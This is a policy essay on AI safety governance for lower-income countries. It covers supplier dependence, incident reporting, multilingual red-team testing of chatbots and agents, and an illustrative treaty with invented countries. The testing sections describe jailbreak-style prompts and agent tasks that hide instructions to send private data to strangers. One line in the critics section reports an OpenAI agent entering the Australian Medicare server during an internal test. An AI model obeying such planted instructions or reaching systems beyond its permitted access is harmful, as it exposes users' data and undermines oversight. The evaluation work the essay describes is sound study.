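Another criticism is that sharing can leave poorer countries more dependent even without conditions attached. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN warns about the power of a few companies while promoting a rapid spread of AI that brings those companies more customers. If a domestic company builds a data centre but fills it with Nvidia chips, runs it on Microsoft or Amazon cloud services and offers an OpenAI model, the country gains capacity but not necessarily control. McNeil thinks the proposed global fund could worsen this dependence if technology companies contribute their own computing time, models and training courses.

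The November rule supports this view. Malaysia had attracted many data centres, yet one decision in Washington changed which chips their owners could buy.

The best reply is that a country does not gain control by staying out. If Zambia waited until it had its own AI industry, its patients and farmers could wait for many years, and the foreign companies would keep their lead. Dependence also matters more when switching suppliers is expensive. Suppose a ministry has a three-year contract at $2 million a year and would have to spend $3 million to move to an equally good rival. At renewal, the supplier could raise its price by almost $1 million a year before the ministry would save money by switching. If the ministry keeps its data in a standard format and regularly tests a second model, switching might cost only $600,000, which would limit the increase to $200,000 a year.

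Open weights, cash grants and training that is not tied to one company's products make it easier to switch suppliers. Having suppliers in more than one country also helps, since Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) point out in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that the rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. A ministry that could switch between an American hosted model and a Chinese open-weight one would be less exposed to a dispute with either government.

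Being able to change suppliers answers only part of McNeil's criticism. It gives a ministry some protection against high prices and sudden withdrawal of service, but no say in how either company builds its models. McNeil wants the UN to consider ways of redistributing control over the infrastructure, but accepts that the UN cannot impose them. The United States and China could do much more, but neither has offered to give up control of its leading companies. In the meantime, a small country could spend part of any AI grant on making it easier to change suppliers, starting with staff who can test a model before the ministry relies on it.

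## What can a country with few AI specialists contribute, and what help does it need first?

A country with few AI specialists can contribute reports from its nurses, bank clerks and police officers, who see how models behave in languages and situations that developers rarely test. It cannot examine a frontier model as thoroughly as the British or American institutes can. It first needs an office to collect these reports and respond to warnings from abroad. Help with shared testing can come later, and many small countries could manage for years without a national AI safety institute.

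### What 24 governments have in place

In November 2026 the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published an assessment of how ready 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI. Yi Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work. Contributors included Huawei, Alibaba and foreign bodies such as Smart Africa. The writing group came from Chinese institutions, and China is one of the 24 countries, so the group was also assessing its own government.

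*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2026) grades each country on 22 indicators, from S at the top to D. It bases the grades on 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents, answered from public information up to 31 August 2026. It treats the top two grades as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements".

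| Indicator | Countries with one of the top two grades, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Watching for signs of new risks | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and shared evaluation | 14 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Controls on deploying AI systems | 5 |

Governments seem better at writing standards and attending meetings than at preparing for an emergency, but the grading rules explain part of this pattern. A country can earn a top grade for deployment controls only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country whose regulator has had no reason to do so cannot qualify, however strong the regulator's powers. The researchers also recorded "no" when they found no evidence, so a working office with a poor website may have counted as missing.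 Both rules probably put small administrations at a disadvantage.

The 13 high-income countries did clearly better than the rest. The eight upper-middle-income countries, which include Brazil, China and South Africa, reached about the same overall level as the three poorer countries, Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The poorer group was weaker on technical testing and accountability. Three countries are far too few to represent the world's lower-income countries, and India, which accounts for a third of the group's grades, has a large software industry. In an area with four indicators, the group has only 12 grades, so changing one could move its result by eight percentage points. Kenya, Zambia and Lesotho were not in the sample.

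Zeng and his co-authors warn that the sample "should not be interpreted as a judgment or ranking" of any country's capacity, and they calculate no national totals. Their results are more useful as a list of common gaps. Eighteen countries lacked stable arrangements for reporting incidents, and at least 15 were high-income or upper-middle-income, so a poor country that started now would not be far behind most of the others.

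### What people see in local use

A developer in California can hire a translator to check a model's Swahili, but the translator may not know which frauds are common in Nairobi. In one, a fraudster sends a message that looks like a mobile-money receipt, then phones to ask for the return of a payment "sent by mistake". Someone who has never used mobile money could see nothing wrong with a request to write such a message. Kenyan bank staff would recognise the fraud at once, and they may notice a new version months before it reaches other countries.

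Everyday use can also reveal rare faults that a test would probably miss. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in every 2,000 medical questions. A 700-question test has about a 70 per cent chance of missing the fault. A group of clinics asking 1,000 questions a week would probably encounter it within a month. But this helps only if a nurse recognises the error and knows whom to tell, and if the clinics can remove patients' names before they share the record.

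### Testing chatbots in ten languages

The international network of AI safety institutes has tried to turn this kind of local knowledge into a shared method. Members ran their first exercise in November 2024, testing one large open-weight model. According to a summary by the Korea AI Safety Institute, the exercise confirmed that members could test in several languages but needed to agree on their methods.

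The second exercise, in 2025, was more ambitious. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from Kenya, Singapore, Japan and six other members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. These included Swahili, Malay, Farsi and Telugu, which is spoken mainly in southern India. The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules.

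Staff at the institutes translated the prompts or corrected machine translations, and Singapore's institute ran the tests. A third AI model then graded each answer as acceptable or not. People who spoke the language also graded the answers, and their grades overrode the model's. On average, they graded 85.1 per cent of one model's answers as acceptable, and 73.7 per cent of the other's.

Answers in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Protection against trickery was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the two models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the prompts that tested this. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

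In Swahili and several other languages, a model sometimes began with a warning but then gave part of the harmful advice anyway. Nonsensical answers were more common in languages with little text online. When asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was a certain person's biological parent, one model switched to English and described the birthplace of an American actress. That answer may be harmless, but it shows that a model can get a low danger score simply because it failed to understand the question.

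Translation also caused problems. Canadian staff graded the Cantonese answers under Canadian law. T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* is out of copyright in Canada, so a prompt that used it no longer tested for copyright violations. India does not belong to the network, so other members supplied the Telugu speakers. They could judge the language well, but somebody in Hyderabad would know more about local laws and frauds.

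The results are only a first indication, because the institutes ran the test once in each language and used few graders. With 100 prompts on a subject, a score of 85 per cent has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so small differences between languages may be due to chance. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Testing agents for fraud and leaks

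In a third exercise, also in 2025, the institutes tested AI agents instead of chatbots. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two agents, one a large closed model and the other a smaller open-weight one. The agents worked in nine languages and used simulated tools. Some tasks asked for help with fraud. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger.

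Most of the tasks came from existing public collections. Kenya wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, all new ones about phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools those ten needed.

| | Chatbots, second exercise | Agents, third exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of acceptable or safe results, better model | 85.1% | about 46% |
| Same, weaker model | 73.7% | about 23% |
| Range across languages | Above 80% for one, above 60% for the other | 33–57% for one, 14–35% for the other |
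| How often grading models disagreed with people | Up to 18.9%, in Japanese | 15–41%, depending on the model and language |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the models and tasks differed. The agents' scores measure competence as well as safety. An agent failed the test if it could not complete a harmless task for technical reasons, which happened in roughly 30 per cent of the English cases. Agents that do badly at both are still a poor choice for a ministry that pays pensions.

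The best argument for involving people who speak the language is that grading models make mistakes. In the agent tests, these mistakes were most frequent in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili, and the grading models were usually too lenient. Two of them classified a request to transfer money out of stolen accounts as harmless. If a model's grades differ from those of human graders on 15 per cent of answers and its overall score is 80 per cent, the human graders' score could be anywhere from 65 to 95 per cent, and a company that relied only on automatic grading would not know where in that range it fell.

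### Are safeguards weaker in smaller languages?

Developers now accept that language can affect safety. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, points to emerging evidence that safety training can work less well outside English, especially in languages with less training text. The brief cites the institutes' joint testing as an example, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

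The joint tests suggest that models are not always safer in languages with more text online. Japanese has an enormous amount, yet it was among the languages in which the chatbots did worst when people tried to trick them. In the agent tests, one model did better in English but the other did not, and no language was consistently safest. The choice of model can matter more than the language. On some subjects, the two chatbots' results in Swahili differed by up to 31 percentage points. A government therefore has to test the model it plans to use rather than infer its safety from the size of the language.

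Vij and colleagues do not say which model got which score, so a Kenyan ministry choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 could not tell from the published results which was safer in Swahili. Anonymous results make it easier for institutes to concentrate on methods without embarrassing a company. But a country that supplies translators and graders could reasonably ask to see the named results for its own languages.

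### Kenya, Southeast Asia and India

Kenya's experience suggests that a country can contribute to serious research with a small team and without owning the AI chips. Kenya is still the only African country on the UK AI Security Institute's (2026) list of network members. Judging by the order of names in the report on the ten-language test, about four of the 46 contributors came from Kenya. Kenyan staff wrote the fraud tasks and helped analyse how agents behaved in the network's cybersecurity tests, which other institutes ran.

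Kenya's position is still fragile. Most funding for AI research there comes from foreign grants and multinational companies, and the country has no dedicated AI law (International Science Council, 2026). A researcher whose salary depends on a technology company may hesitate to publish a bad result about its model. The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub* reports that the country plans to spend 152 billion shillings, or about $1.2 billion, on building an AI industry, but this is not a safety budget. Training may improve through a UN-supported network for AI capacity building, which JKUAT (2026), a public university near Nairobi, joined as a founding member in July.

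Elsewhere in Africa, independent groups already have some of the necessary skills. Masakhane, a volunteer network started in 2019, builds language data and tools for African languages. The ILINA Program in Nairobi and AI Safety South Africa in Cape Town train people to study the risks of advanced AI. A government could ask such groups to write and grade tests long before it could hire its own team.

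In October 2025, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations declared that it would establish a regional AI Safety Network (ASEAN, 2025). The network is to share knowledge, coordinate research and support national safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The leaders left ministers to decide how it would work and be funded. In January 2026, the ministers endorsed the declaration and agreed to base the network's secretariat in Kuala Lumpur, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Malaysia is to host the secretariat permanently and expects help from outside partners, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*.

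A regional body suits Southeast Asia because Singapore already leads the institutes' language tests, which left out the languages of neighbours such as Cambodia and Laos. Japan has agreed to help Cambodia develop a language model for Khmer, according to The Nation's *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI development initiative* (2026). The people who collect Khmer text for that project could also write Khmer safety tests at little extra cost.

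India's government announced its own institute in January 2025. It coordinates work at universities and other partners instead of gathering its researchers in one place. India's 2024 national AI plan set aside about 205 million rupees ($2.4 million) for "safe and trusted AI". That was 0.2 per cent of the plan's budget, but it would be a large sum for Lesotho.

### What to build first

A sensible order for outside help would let a country benefit from each step even if the next one never happened.

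1. **A contact point and incident reporting.** Two extra specialists could join the team that already handles cyberattacks, for about $80,000 a year. They would need a telephone that somebody always answers, and a short form that asks what happened, which system was involved and how serious the harm was. Hospitals, banks and phone companies would send them reports from inside the country.
2. **Shared testing.** The country would join a regional group, contribute prompts in its own languages and grade the answers, while a better-equipped partner ran the models.
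3. **A national institute.** This makes sense once there is enough work to keep specialists busy, for example because the government buys many AI systems or the country hosts a large data centre.

The contact point should come first because a warning is useless if nobody reads it, as Australia discovered when OpenAI's email sat in a public inbox. Governments are also most likely to agree on this step. In September 2026, Singapore's minister Tan Kiat How said that countries with different approaches to regulation could still find common ground on evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). Donors could test the contact point cheaply by telephoning at three in the morning and timing how long it takes to reach someone who understands the message. Larger drills could follow the example of the World Health Organization,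 which rehearsed a disease outbreak with several countries in April 2026.

Shared testing need not take much labour. Suppose a translator needs five minutes for each of 699 prompts, and two people each spend three minutes grading every answer from two models. The whole job would take about 200 hours, or five weeks of work for one person. Neighbouring countries can share the work. Kenya and Tanzania, for example, could use many of the same Swahili prompts and rewrite only those that depend on national law. Free software and guidance already exist. The tools that Singapore used are open to anyone, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, starts with how to decide what a test is for.

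The graders should be paid, because their work improves products that foreign companies sell. If they worked for free, poor countries would be subsidizing those companies. Developers could pay into a common fund for this, and promise to answer each report by either making a correction or explaining why they won't.

A national institute costs much more. Canada gave its institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, about US$7 million a year. A smaller institute with ten specialists paid $40,000 each would spend $400,000 a year on salaries, plus the cost of computers. Rich countries or AI companies could easily hire away its best staff. For most small countries, a share in a regional institute would be safer.

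Countries can take these steps in different orders. India began with an institute, while Kenya was helping with international tests when its government was still training most of its officials in AI. A country that already has good university researchers could start testing immediately, but it would still need somewhere to report their findings.

### Should electricity and schools come first?

The strongest objection to this is that poor countries have more urgent needs. If connecting a rural home to electricity costs $1,000, the $80,000 a year for a contact point could connect 80 homes annually instead. Electricity would certainly help children who study after dark, while the contact point might go years without receiving a serious warning. Most people in sub-Saharan Africa were still offline in 2023, so chatbots were no use to them.

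People who never go online can still depend on AI. A ministry may use it to decide who receives a pension, and a village shop cannot pay its suppliers if the bank's systems are down. In a hypothetical country where a payment system failure costs $2 million a day, a contact point that costs $80,000 a year would pay for itself by shortening one such failure by a day every 25 years. The contact point would also handle ordinary cyberattacks, which are much more common.

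The objection is far stronger against a national institute. The annual budget of Canada's institute would connect about 7,000 homes, and a country where few offices use AI would get little in return. Staffing is also a concern, because in a country with a dozen people who understand AI, assigning two of them to international warnings could leave the tax office or the power company without anyone to fix its systems. Sharing staff with the cyberattack team reduces this problem, since the same people can keep public services running between warnings.

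Donors can also change the choice by paying for the contact point with money that would not otherwise go to schools. They have a reason to, because a fraud that a bank clerk in Lusaka reports today may reach their citizens next month. Zambia would be right to refuse if they took the money from an education grant.

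## What would a workable agreement require of three different countries?

A workable agreement would require most from countries where companies train frontier models, less from countries that host large data centres, and very little from countries that only use AI. A country's income would affect who pays for compliance and how long the country has to complete the paperwork, but it would not excuse anyone from testing a frontier model before release. Several published designs contain parts of this, but they differ on who should be in charge, and the most detailed one includes no funding for poorer members' costs.

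### Three published designs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, has written the most detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It argues that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction and that governments should stop anyone from building it until they know how to do so safely. An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

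The MIRI draft limits training runs by the number of operations, or single arithmetic steps, that they use. It bans new runs above 10²⁴ operations, requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and does not restrict smaller ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale. But most projects in poorer countries use far less computation. The Kyrgyz speech model that took six hours to train on eight processors would have used about a sixtieth of the lower limit, if those processors were as fast as Nvidia's H100.

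The draft's limit on chips would affect more countries. Any group of more than 16 H100-type chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A university with two eight-chip servers would not exceed the limit, but a third server in the same building would bring it under continuous monitoring. Its government would have 120 days to register the chips and would then have to update the register every 90 days.

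The United States and China would run the MIRI agreement through a two-member council, which could later admit others. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve every training run between the two limits, wherever it took place. The council could also amend the agreement without a vote of the other member countries. The council would pay for the common institutions, but each country would have to set up its own agency to enforce the research bans, and the draft provides no fund to help.

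By contrast, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) proposes a UN-centred platform, AI development funds, long-term training, and duties that vary with a country's level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation". Yi Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led this work before leading the assessment of 24 countries, and its writing group also came from Chinese institutions.

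These three measures can conflict. China, for example, has leading AI developers but calls itself a developing country. The framework makes leading developers responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models, which covers Chinese companies but doesn't specify how much the Chinese government would have to do. The framework's appendix of recommendations also contains no numerical thresholds, deadlines or exit clause, so a government could endorse all of it without knowing what it had agreed to do.

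The third design in the table is the certification plan by Trager and colleagues, in which an international body certifies countries and members refuse certain trade with uncertified ones.

| | Certification plan | Scher and colleagues | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Civilian AI | Large training runs, AI chips and some research | Nearly all AI, from fake videos to loss of human control |
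| Trigger for duties | Membership; a country must meet the minimum standards | 10²² and 10²⁴ operations; more than 16 chips | No numbers |
| Differentiation | One standard, with help for states that lack staff | Same limits for all; lighter checks at sensitive sites | By development, technology and governance |
| Transparency | International staff assess national regulators | Chip registers; inspectors see training code and data | Regular national reports and shared risk information |
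| Funding | Possible help with monitoring and technology | The US and China pay for common bodies | Development funds, bonds and debt relief |
| Enforcement | Bans on some imports and chip exports | Sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military action | Public assessments, reputation and arbitration |
| Exit | A country that leaves loses its certificate | 12 months' notice and surrender of large chip clusters | Pressure on reputation; no exit clause |

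Although MIRI works in Berkeley and the World Internet Conference mainly in Beijing, both groups accept that somebody should be able to stop a developer in an emergency, but they disagree about who that should be. The MIRI draft lets a technical body pause a training run that shows worrying capabilities, and the World Internet Conference wants a way to suspend dangerous research and deployments quickly.

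Proposals made on behalf of developing countries are less complete. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) examines how these countries participate in treaties, standards and summits, and recommends that governments do more to build research capacity and develop AI policy. These steps would help a country take part in an agreement, but they do not specify its terms. The Group of Friends' requests in Geneva, such as shared testing data and help with data centres, are useful for judging a treaty, but they do not specify who would pay or provide the data.

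### An illustrative agreement

The author devised the following design as an illustration, and no government has proposed it. The countries, thresholds and sums are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| What happens in the country | Main duties | When they begin |
|---|---|---|
| People and public bodies use AI | A contact point for warnings; help with investigations; a one-page yearly declaration of chips and planned data centres | Contact point: 12 months after the first grant. Declaration: after one year |
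| It has 5,000 or more H100-type chips in total | A chip register; checks on large customers; a right of entry for inspectors | Existing sites: within 180 days. New sites: on opening |
| A company trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Notice before training; outside tests before release; monitoring of AI agents; incident notices within 72 hours; protection for whistleblowers | At once, with no grace period |

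Every country has the duties in the first row, and the other rows add to them. California's law on frontier AI also uses 10²⁶ operations. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 5,000 chips would need nearly eight months to perform that many, so a country enters the second row before anyone there can easily train a frontier model. The third row also covers any model that does as well on agreed tests for dangerous capabilities as one above the threshold. Otherwise, a company with a more efficient method could avoid the rules. If a company trains its model abroad, both its home country and the host country are responsible.

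Basing duties on activity departs from a common principle in international law. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) describes an approach that ties a state's duties to its capabilities, with the climate treaties as a major example. That approach is fair when a duty costs money that a poor country lacks. But a country where a company can afford to train a frontier model can also pay the much smaller cost of testing it, or borrow testers from abroad.

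A country's income mainly affects how much it pays and when its paperwork is due. A common fund pays all the agreed extra costs of low-income members and half those of middle-income hosts. Poorer countries also have three years before they must file full annual reports, and a late grant postpones any administrative deadline that depends on it.

The public can read the rules and a short summary of each country's compliance. Other governments see the chip totals and the inspectors' conclusions, while only inspectors see detailed test results and floor plans. A government affected by an incident immediately receives the details it needs.

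If outside testers find a danger on an agreed list, the developer must stop the training or deployment for 30 days. Extending the stop or changing the thresholds requires a majority of the countries with frontier developers and a majority of the others. A member that breaks the rules first gets help, then a warning. After that, the other members may stop large chip shipments to it for up to 90 days at a time, or keep an untested model out of their markets. They must not cut off incident warnings or funding for the contact point.

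The exit clause draws on Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). Finke looked at treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none sets conditions for ending the whole treaty. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation decides what must be true before the limits can be relaxed. An expiry date alone is easier to check, but developers who expect the limits to end can spend the last year preparing for a burst of training.

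The illustrative agreement runs for six years, with annual reviews of the thresholds and a conference on renewal in the fifth year. If the conference fails, testing and incident notices continue for another year. A member may leave with 12 months' notice, as in the MIRI draft. Finke prefers four months because countries under a cap need to react if an outsider catches up, and the fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build. That reason is weaker here because members may train models of any size if they test them.

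### Norland, which trains frontier models

Norland is a rich country whose companies release ten frontier models a year. Suppose outside tests cost $5 million per model, and each release is delayed by two weeks, which reduces profit by $10 million. This costs the companies $150 million a year. The government spends $30 million on a regulator with 150 staff and contributes $100 million to the common budget, bringing the total to $280 million.

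The common budget is $400 million a year. Inspectors and a permanent incident office take $120 million of it. The rest goes to 80 poorer members:

- $6 million covers the compliance costs of 60 countries that only use AI, at $100,000 each.
- $10 million covers half the costs of 20 host countries, at $500,000 each.
- $240 million provides development grants of $4 million to each of the 60 user countries.
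- $24 million is a reserve for emergencies, such as replacing a health service's AI system after a developer withdraws it.

Countries with frontier developers pay three-quarters of the budget, in proportion to how much they train. Norland accounts for a third of that training, so it pays a quarter of the total budget. Other rich members pay the remaining quarter. The annual budget is about a quarter larger than the ozone fund's annual budget for 2024 to 2026, so governments have agreed to sums of similar size before. All contributions are compulsory, and the same budget pays for inspections and grants.

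Norland's main benefit is that its rivals must test their models too. If a serious AI accident would cost Norland $50 billion, the agreement pays for itself once it lowers the yearly chance of one by 0.56 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small. Norland's companies could argue that the actual reduction is smaller, though they would find it harder to argue that they can't afford the tests.

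Most of Norland's deadlines come before those of the other two countries. Its testing law must be in force when the agreement begins, and companies have a year to test frontier models that are already on sale. Inspectors also visit Norland before they visit any host country.

### Meridia, which hosts data centres

Meridia is a middle-income country where foreign companies run 30,000 H100-type chips. If the chips rent for $2 an hour and customers use them 60 per cent of the time, each chip brings in about $10,500 a year, for a total of about $315 million.

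If the chip register and customer checks cost the operators $50 a chip, they would pay $1.5 million in total, or about half a per cent of their revenue. They might also lose customers who don't want to identify themselves. If those customers made up 2 per cent of sales, the operators would lose $6.3 million in revenue, and the government, which taxes sales at 5 per cent, would lose about $300,000. Ten inspectors and their computer systems would cost $1 million a year, and the fund would pay half. Including the lost tax, the government's total cost would be about $800,000 a year.

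In return, Meridia gets a more reliable supply of chips. The illustrative agreement copies a useful rule from the MIRI draft, a presumption that members may sell each other AI chips. If Meridia wanted to add 10,000 chips and a foreign licence took six months, the operators would lose about $52 million in revenue and the government $2.6 million in tax. Avoiding one such delay would cover its compliance costs for about three years. But this only works if chip-making countries accept the rule, and the American regulations of November 2026 make such sales harder.

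Meridia may have to start with almost no relevant law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no rules on general-purpose models in South Africa, which withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. Eight of the jurisdictions studied had negotiated or signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but it gave them no duties aimed at general-purpose models. A country in this position could not pass a full AI law in 180 days, so it could put the right of entry and the customer checks into data centre licences first and write a broader law later.

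### Sabana, which only uses AI

Sabana is a low-income country of 15 million people with a few dozen AI chips. Its clinics use a foreign model over the internet. It needs two extra specialists for the contact point, at $80,000 a year, and another $20,000 for the yearly declaration and testing in local languages. The fund pays for all of this.

Sabana's $4 million development grant comes to only 27 cents a person. It could pay for 100 specialists at $40,000 each, or rural internet connections if the government needs those more. The grant does not depend on the country's foreign policy, and Sabana may buy from American, Chinese or local suppliers.

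The agreement also gives Sabana rights against developers that it could not enforce alone. Developers must notify it of incidents within 72 hours and give it named safety test results for its own languages. They must also investigate faults that its clinics report, and may not respond by withdrawing the service from Sabana alone.

Sabana still gives something up, because a safety test could delay or prevent the release of a strong open-weight model that its companies wanted. If tests prevent a release, the developer must offer poorer members supervised access at cost for two years, which is less useful than a permanent copy but better than no access. Sabana also loses some of its specialists' time, so inspectors check its declaration only once every five years unless they have evidence of an undeclared data centre.

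### When Meridia begins to train a frontier model

Suppose a company in Meridia decides to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Training would take about four months on 20,000 of the country's chips and cost roughly $112 million in computing time. The MIRI draft would forbid this run in Meridia, as it would in the United States, because it is 200 times the draft's limit. The illustrative agreement would permit the run but move Meridia into the third row of the table before training begins.

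Because the company might not disclose its plans, data centres must report any customer that uses more than 150,000 chip-days in a year, about an eighth of what a model at the threshold needs. A job on 20,000 chips exceeds that in just over a week. Running a popular chatbot might also exceed it without any training, so inspectors would need to ask what the chips were used for.

Meridia has no institute that can test the finished model, so the common office must offer it a qualified team within 30 days. The fund pays half the $5 million bill for Meridia's first two models, and even the full bill would be less than 5 per cent of the computing cost. Meridia's contribution as a country with a frontier developer also rises in steps over three years.

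The testers might come from Norland, whose companies don't want a new competitor. Meridia may therefore choose from a list of teams and reject any individual tester. To keep a delay abroad from stopping Meridia's project, tests must end within 60 days unless they find a listed danger, and Meridia can hire any accredited team if the office fails to provide one on time. Even if the office is late, the company may not release the model untested.

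Meridia also gains a vote among the countries with frontier developers. If that group were closed to new members, like the nuclear treaty's list of weapon states, Meridia would have a good reason to train its model in secret or leave the agreement.

### When a government cites "national priorities"

Two years later, Meridia's register shows 4,000 fewer chips at one site than the operator bought. Inspectors ask to visit, but the government refuses because the cyclone warning service, which officials call a national priority, also runs from the same building.

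The concern may be genuine, but a right to refuse inspection on these grounds would make the agreement ineffective. Any government can call a data centre a priority, and those with something to hide would do so most often. The exception should therefore let Meridia influence when and how the inspection takes place, but not refuse it.

The MIRI draft already contains several such limits. A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours, but both that country and the one requesting the visit must approve the inspectors. A country normally faces at most 20 such inspections a year, and sites that matter for national security can have more automatic checks and fewer foreign visitors. The visits are modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but countries may be reluctant to request them. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because the request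 is such a serious accusation. Under the illustrative agreement, a large gap in a chip register triggers a visit automatically, so no government has to accuse another.

If Meridia invokes the exception, the procedure is as follows:

1. Within 24 hours, the government names the service at risk and proposes another way to answer the inspectors' question. It could suggest a night visit, or ask them to check the chips one room at a time.
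2. Inspectors watch the exits, and the operator immediately places its records in sealed storage.
3. A panel of three decides within 48 hours whether the alternative would work. Meridia chooses one member, the inspectors choose one, and the third comes by lot from countries not involved.
4. If the panel rejects the alternative, the inspectors enter within five days of their first request. Meridia may cover unrelated equipment and escort them.

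Delaying a visit by five days does little to make a chip count less accurate if someone watches the doors. Four thousand chips fill 500 servers of about 130 kilograms each, and 65 tonnes of equipment is too much to remove unnoticed. But an operator can delete files in minutes, so the records must be sealed at once, even while the government is still arguing about the visit.

If Meridia still refuses, the public summary records that inspectors could not verify the site, and the other members may suspend large chip shipments for 90 days at a time. Sabana would keep its grant even if its government supported Meridia in the dispute. Every country, including Norland, may use the exception twice a year. If Norland could refuse inspectors for national security reasons but Meridia could not refuse them because of cyclone warnings, few developing countries would accept the rule.

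### Which duties can bend

A country can delay a duty if the delay mainly affects that country, or if others can repair the damage later. Annual reports, national testing offices and full staffing of a regulator can all wait on these grounds. So can Sabana's contact point, as long as a neighbour answers its calls in the meantime. Governments can also choose which ministry does the work, and whether to use a special AI law or existing laws.

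A duty should be the same for every country if one failure to meet it could seriously harm other countries before anyone can act. This applies to tests before a frontier release, the 72-hour notice, the emergency stop, and the duty to keep records and eventually admit inspectors. Testing an open-weight model six months after its release, for example, would be too late, because a government cannot recall the model if it proves dangerous.

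The chip register falls in between. An honest mistake about 50 chips in Meridia can wait for the next update, but a gap of 4,000 must be dealt with sooner, because 4,000 chips is most of the number a country needs to enter the second row.

### What critics on each side would say

Scher and colleagues would object that this agreement lets the most dangerous work continue. They argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make superintelligent AI safe, and that governments must act before a dangerous model exists. A test before release comes too late if the model does harm inside the company or escapes from it. OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare server during an internal test. Advance notice and the emergency stop reduce this problem but do not solve it. If the risk is as high as Scher and colleagues believe, their cap is the better design, whatever its drawbacks.

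They also say that the political will for such a cap doesn't exist. Their own plan would start with smaller steps, such as American and Chinese declarations of data centres and advance notice of large training runs. The illustrative agreement includes both steps, so a government that wants a cap later has little reason to oppose the agreement now, unless it fears that a weaker agreement would make everyone complacent.

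Thresholds will cause growing conflict. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After three years, a company could do with 185 chips what once took 5,000. Safety advocates would want to lower the threshold to match, but a country that spent an equal share of the proposed $3 billion UN fund on chips would have about 575. That would put it over the lowered threshold, so aid meant to help it develop would make it a host subject to registers and inspections. Testing models for dangerous capabilities avoids some of this conflict, but only for declared models.

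Military sites leave a larger gap. The illustrative agreement requires chips entering these sites to be counted but does not let inspectors see how the chips are used, because Norland would not sign otherwise. If Norland's armed forces had 200,000 chips, they could train a model at the 10²⁶ threshold in about six days.

Countries outside the agreement could also cause problems. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the best argument for involving more countries may be that only a global system can work. The grants and the supply of chips give most governments a reason to join, but a country that makes its own chips would need a different reason.

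Meridia could object on sovereignty grounds that the rules favour countries that developed AI early. Norland's companies built their businesses before anyone had to test a model, and they now have the money and staff to pass the tests. Equal duties do not make up for that head start. Help with the first two models reduces the cost, but Meridia might reasonably ask for more, such as access to Norland's safety research.

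Many governments would also ask who wrote the rules. The World Internet Conference cites a UN count of participation in seven major AI governance initiatives. Only seven of the 193 member states had taken part in all of them, and 118 had taken part in none. Requiring two majorities lets countries without frontier developers block a change they dislike. But if only three countries have such developers, any two of them can also block a change, even if every other country wants it.

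Chip supply is the hardest problem for Meridia. It would open its data centres to inspectors in exchange for a promise of supply that another government could break in a day, as quickly as Washington upset Malaysia's expectations in November 2026. Meridia cannot force a chip-making country to sell, but it could sign the agreement and delay the inspectors' right of entry until the main chip-making countries have ratified the supply rule. Its ratification could also state that this right lapses if those countries stop deliveries without a finding against Meridia.
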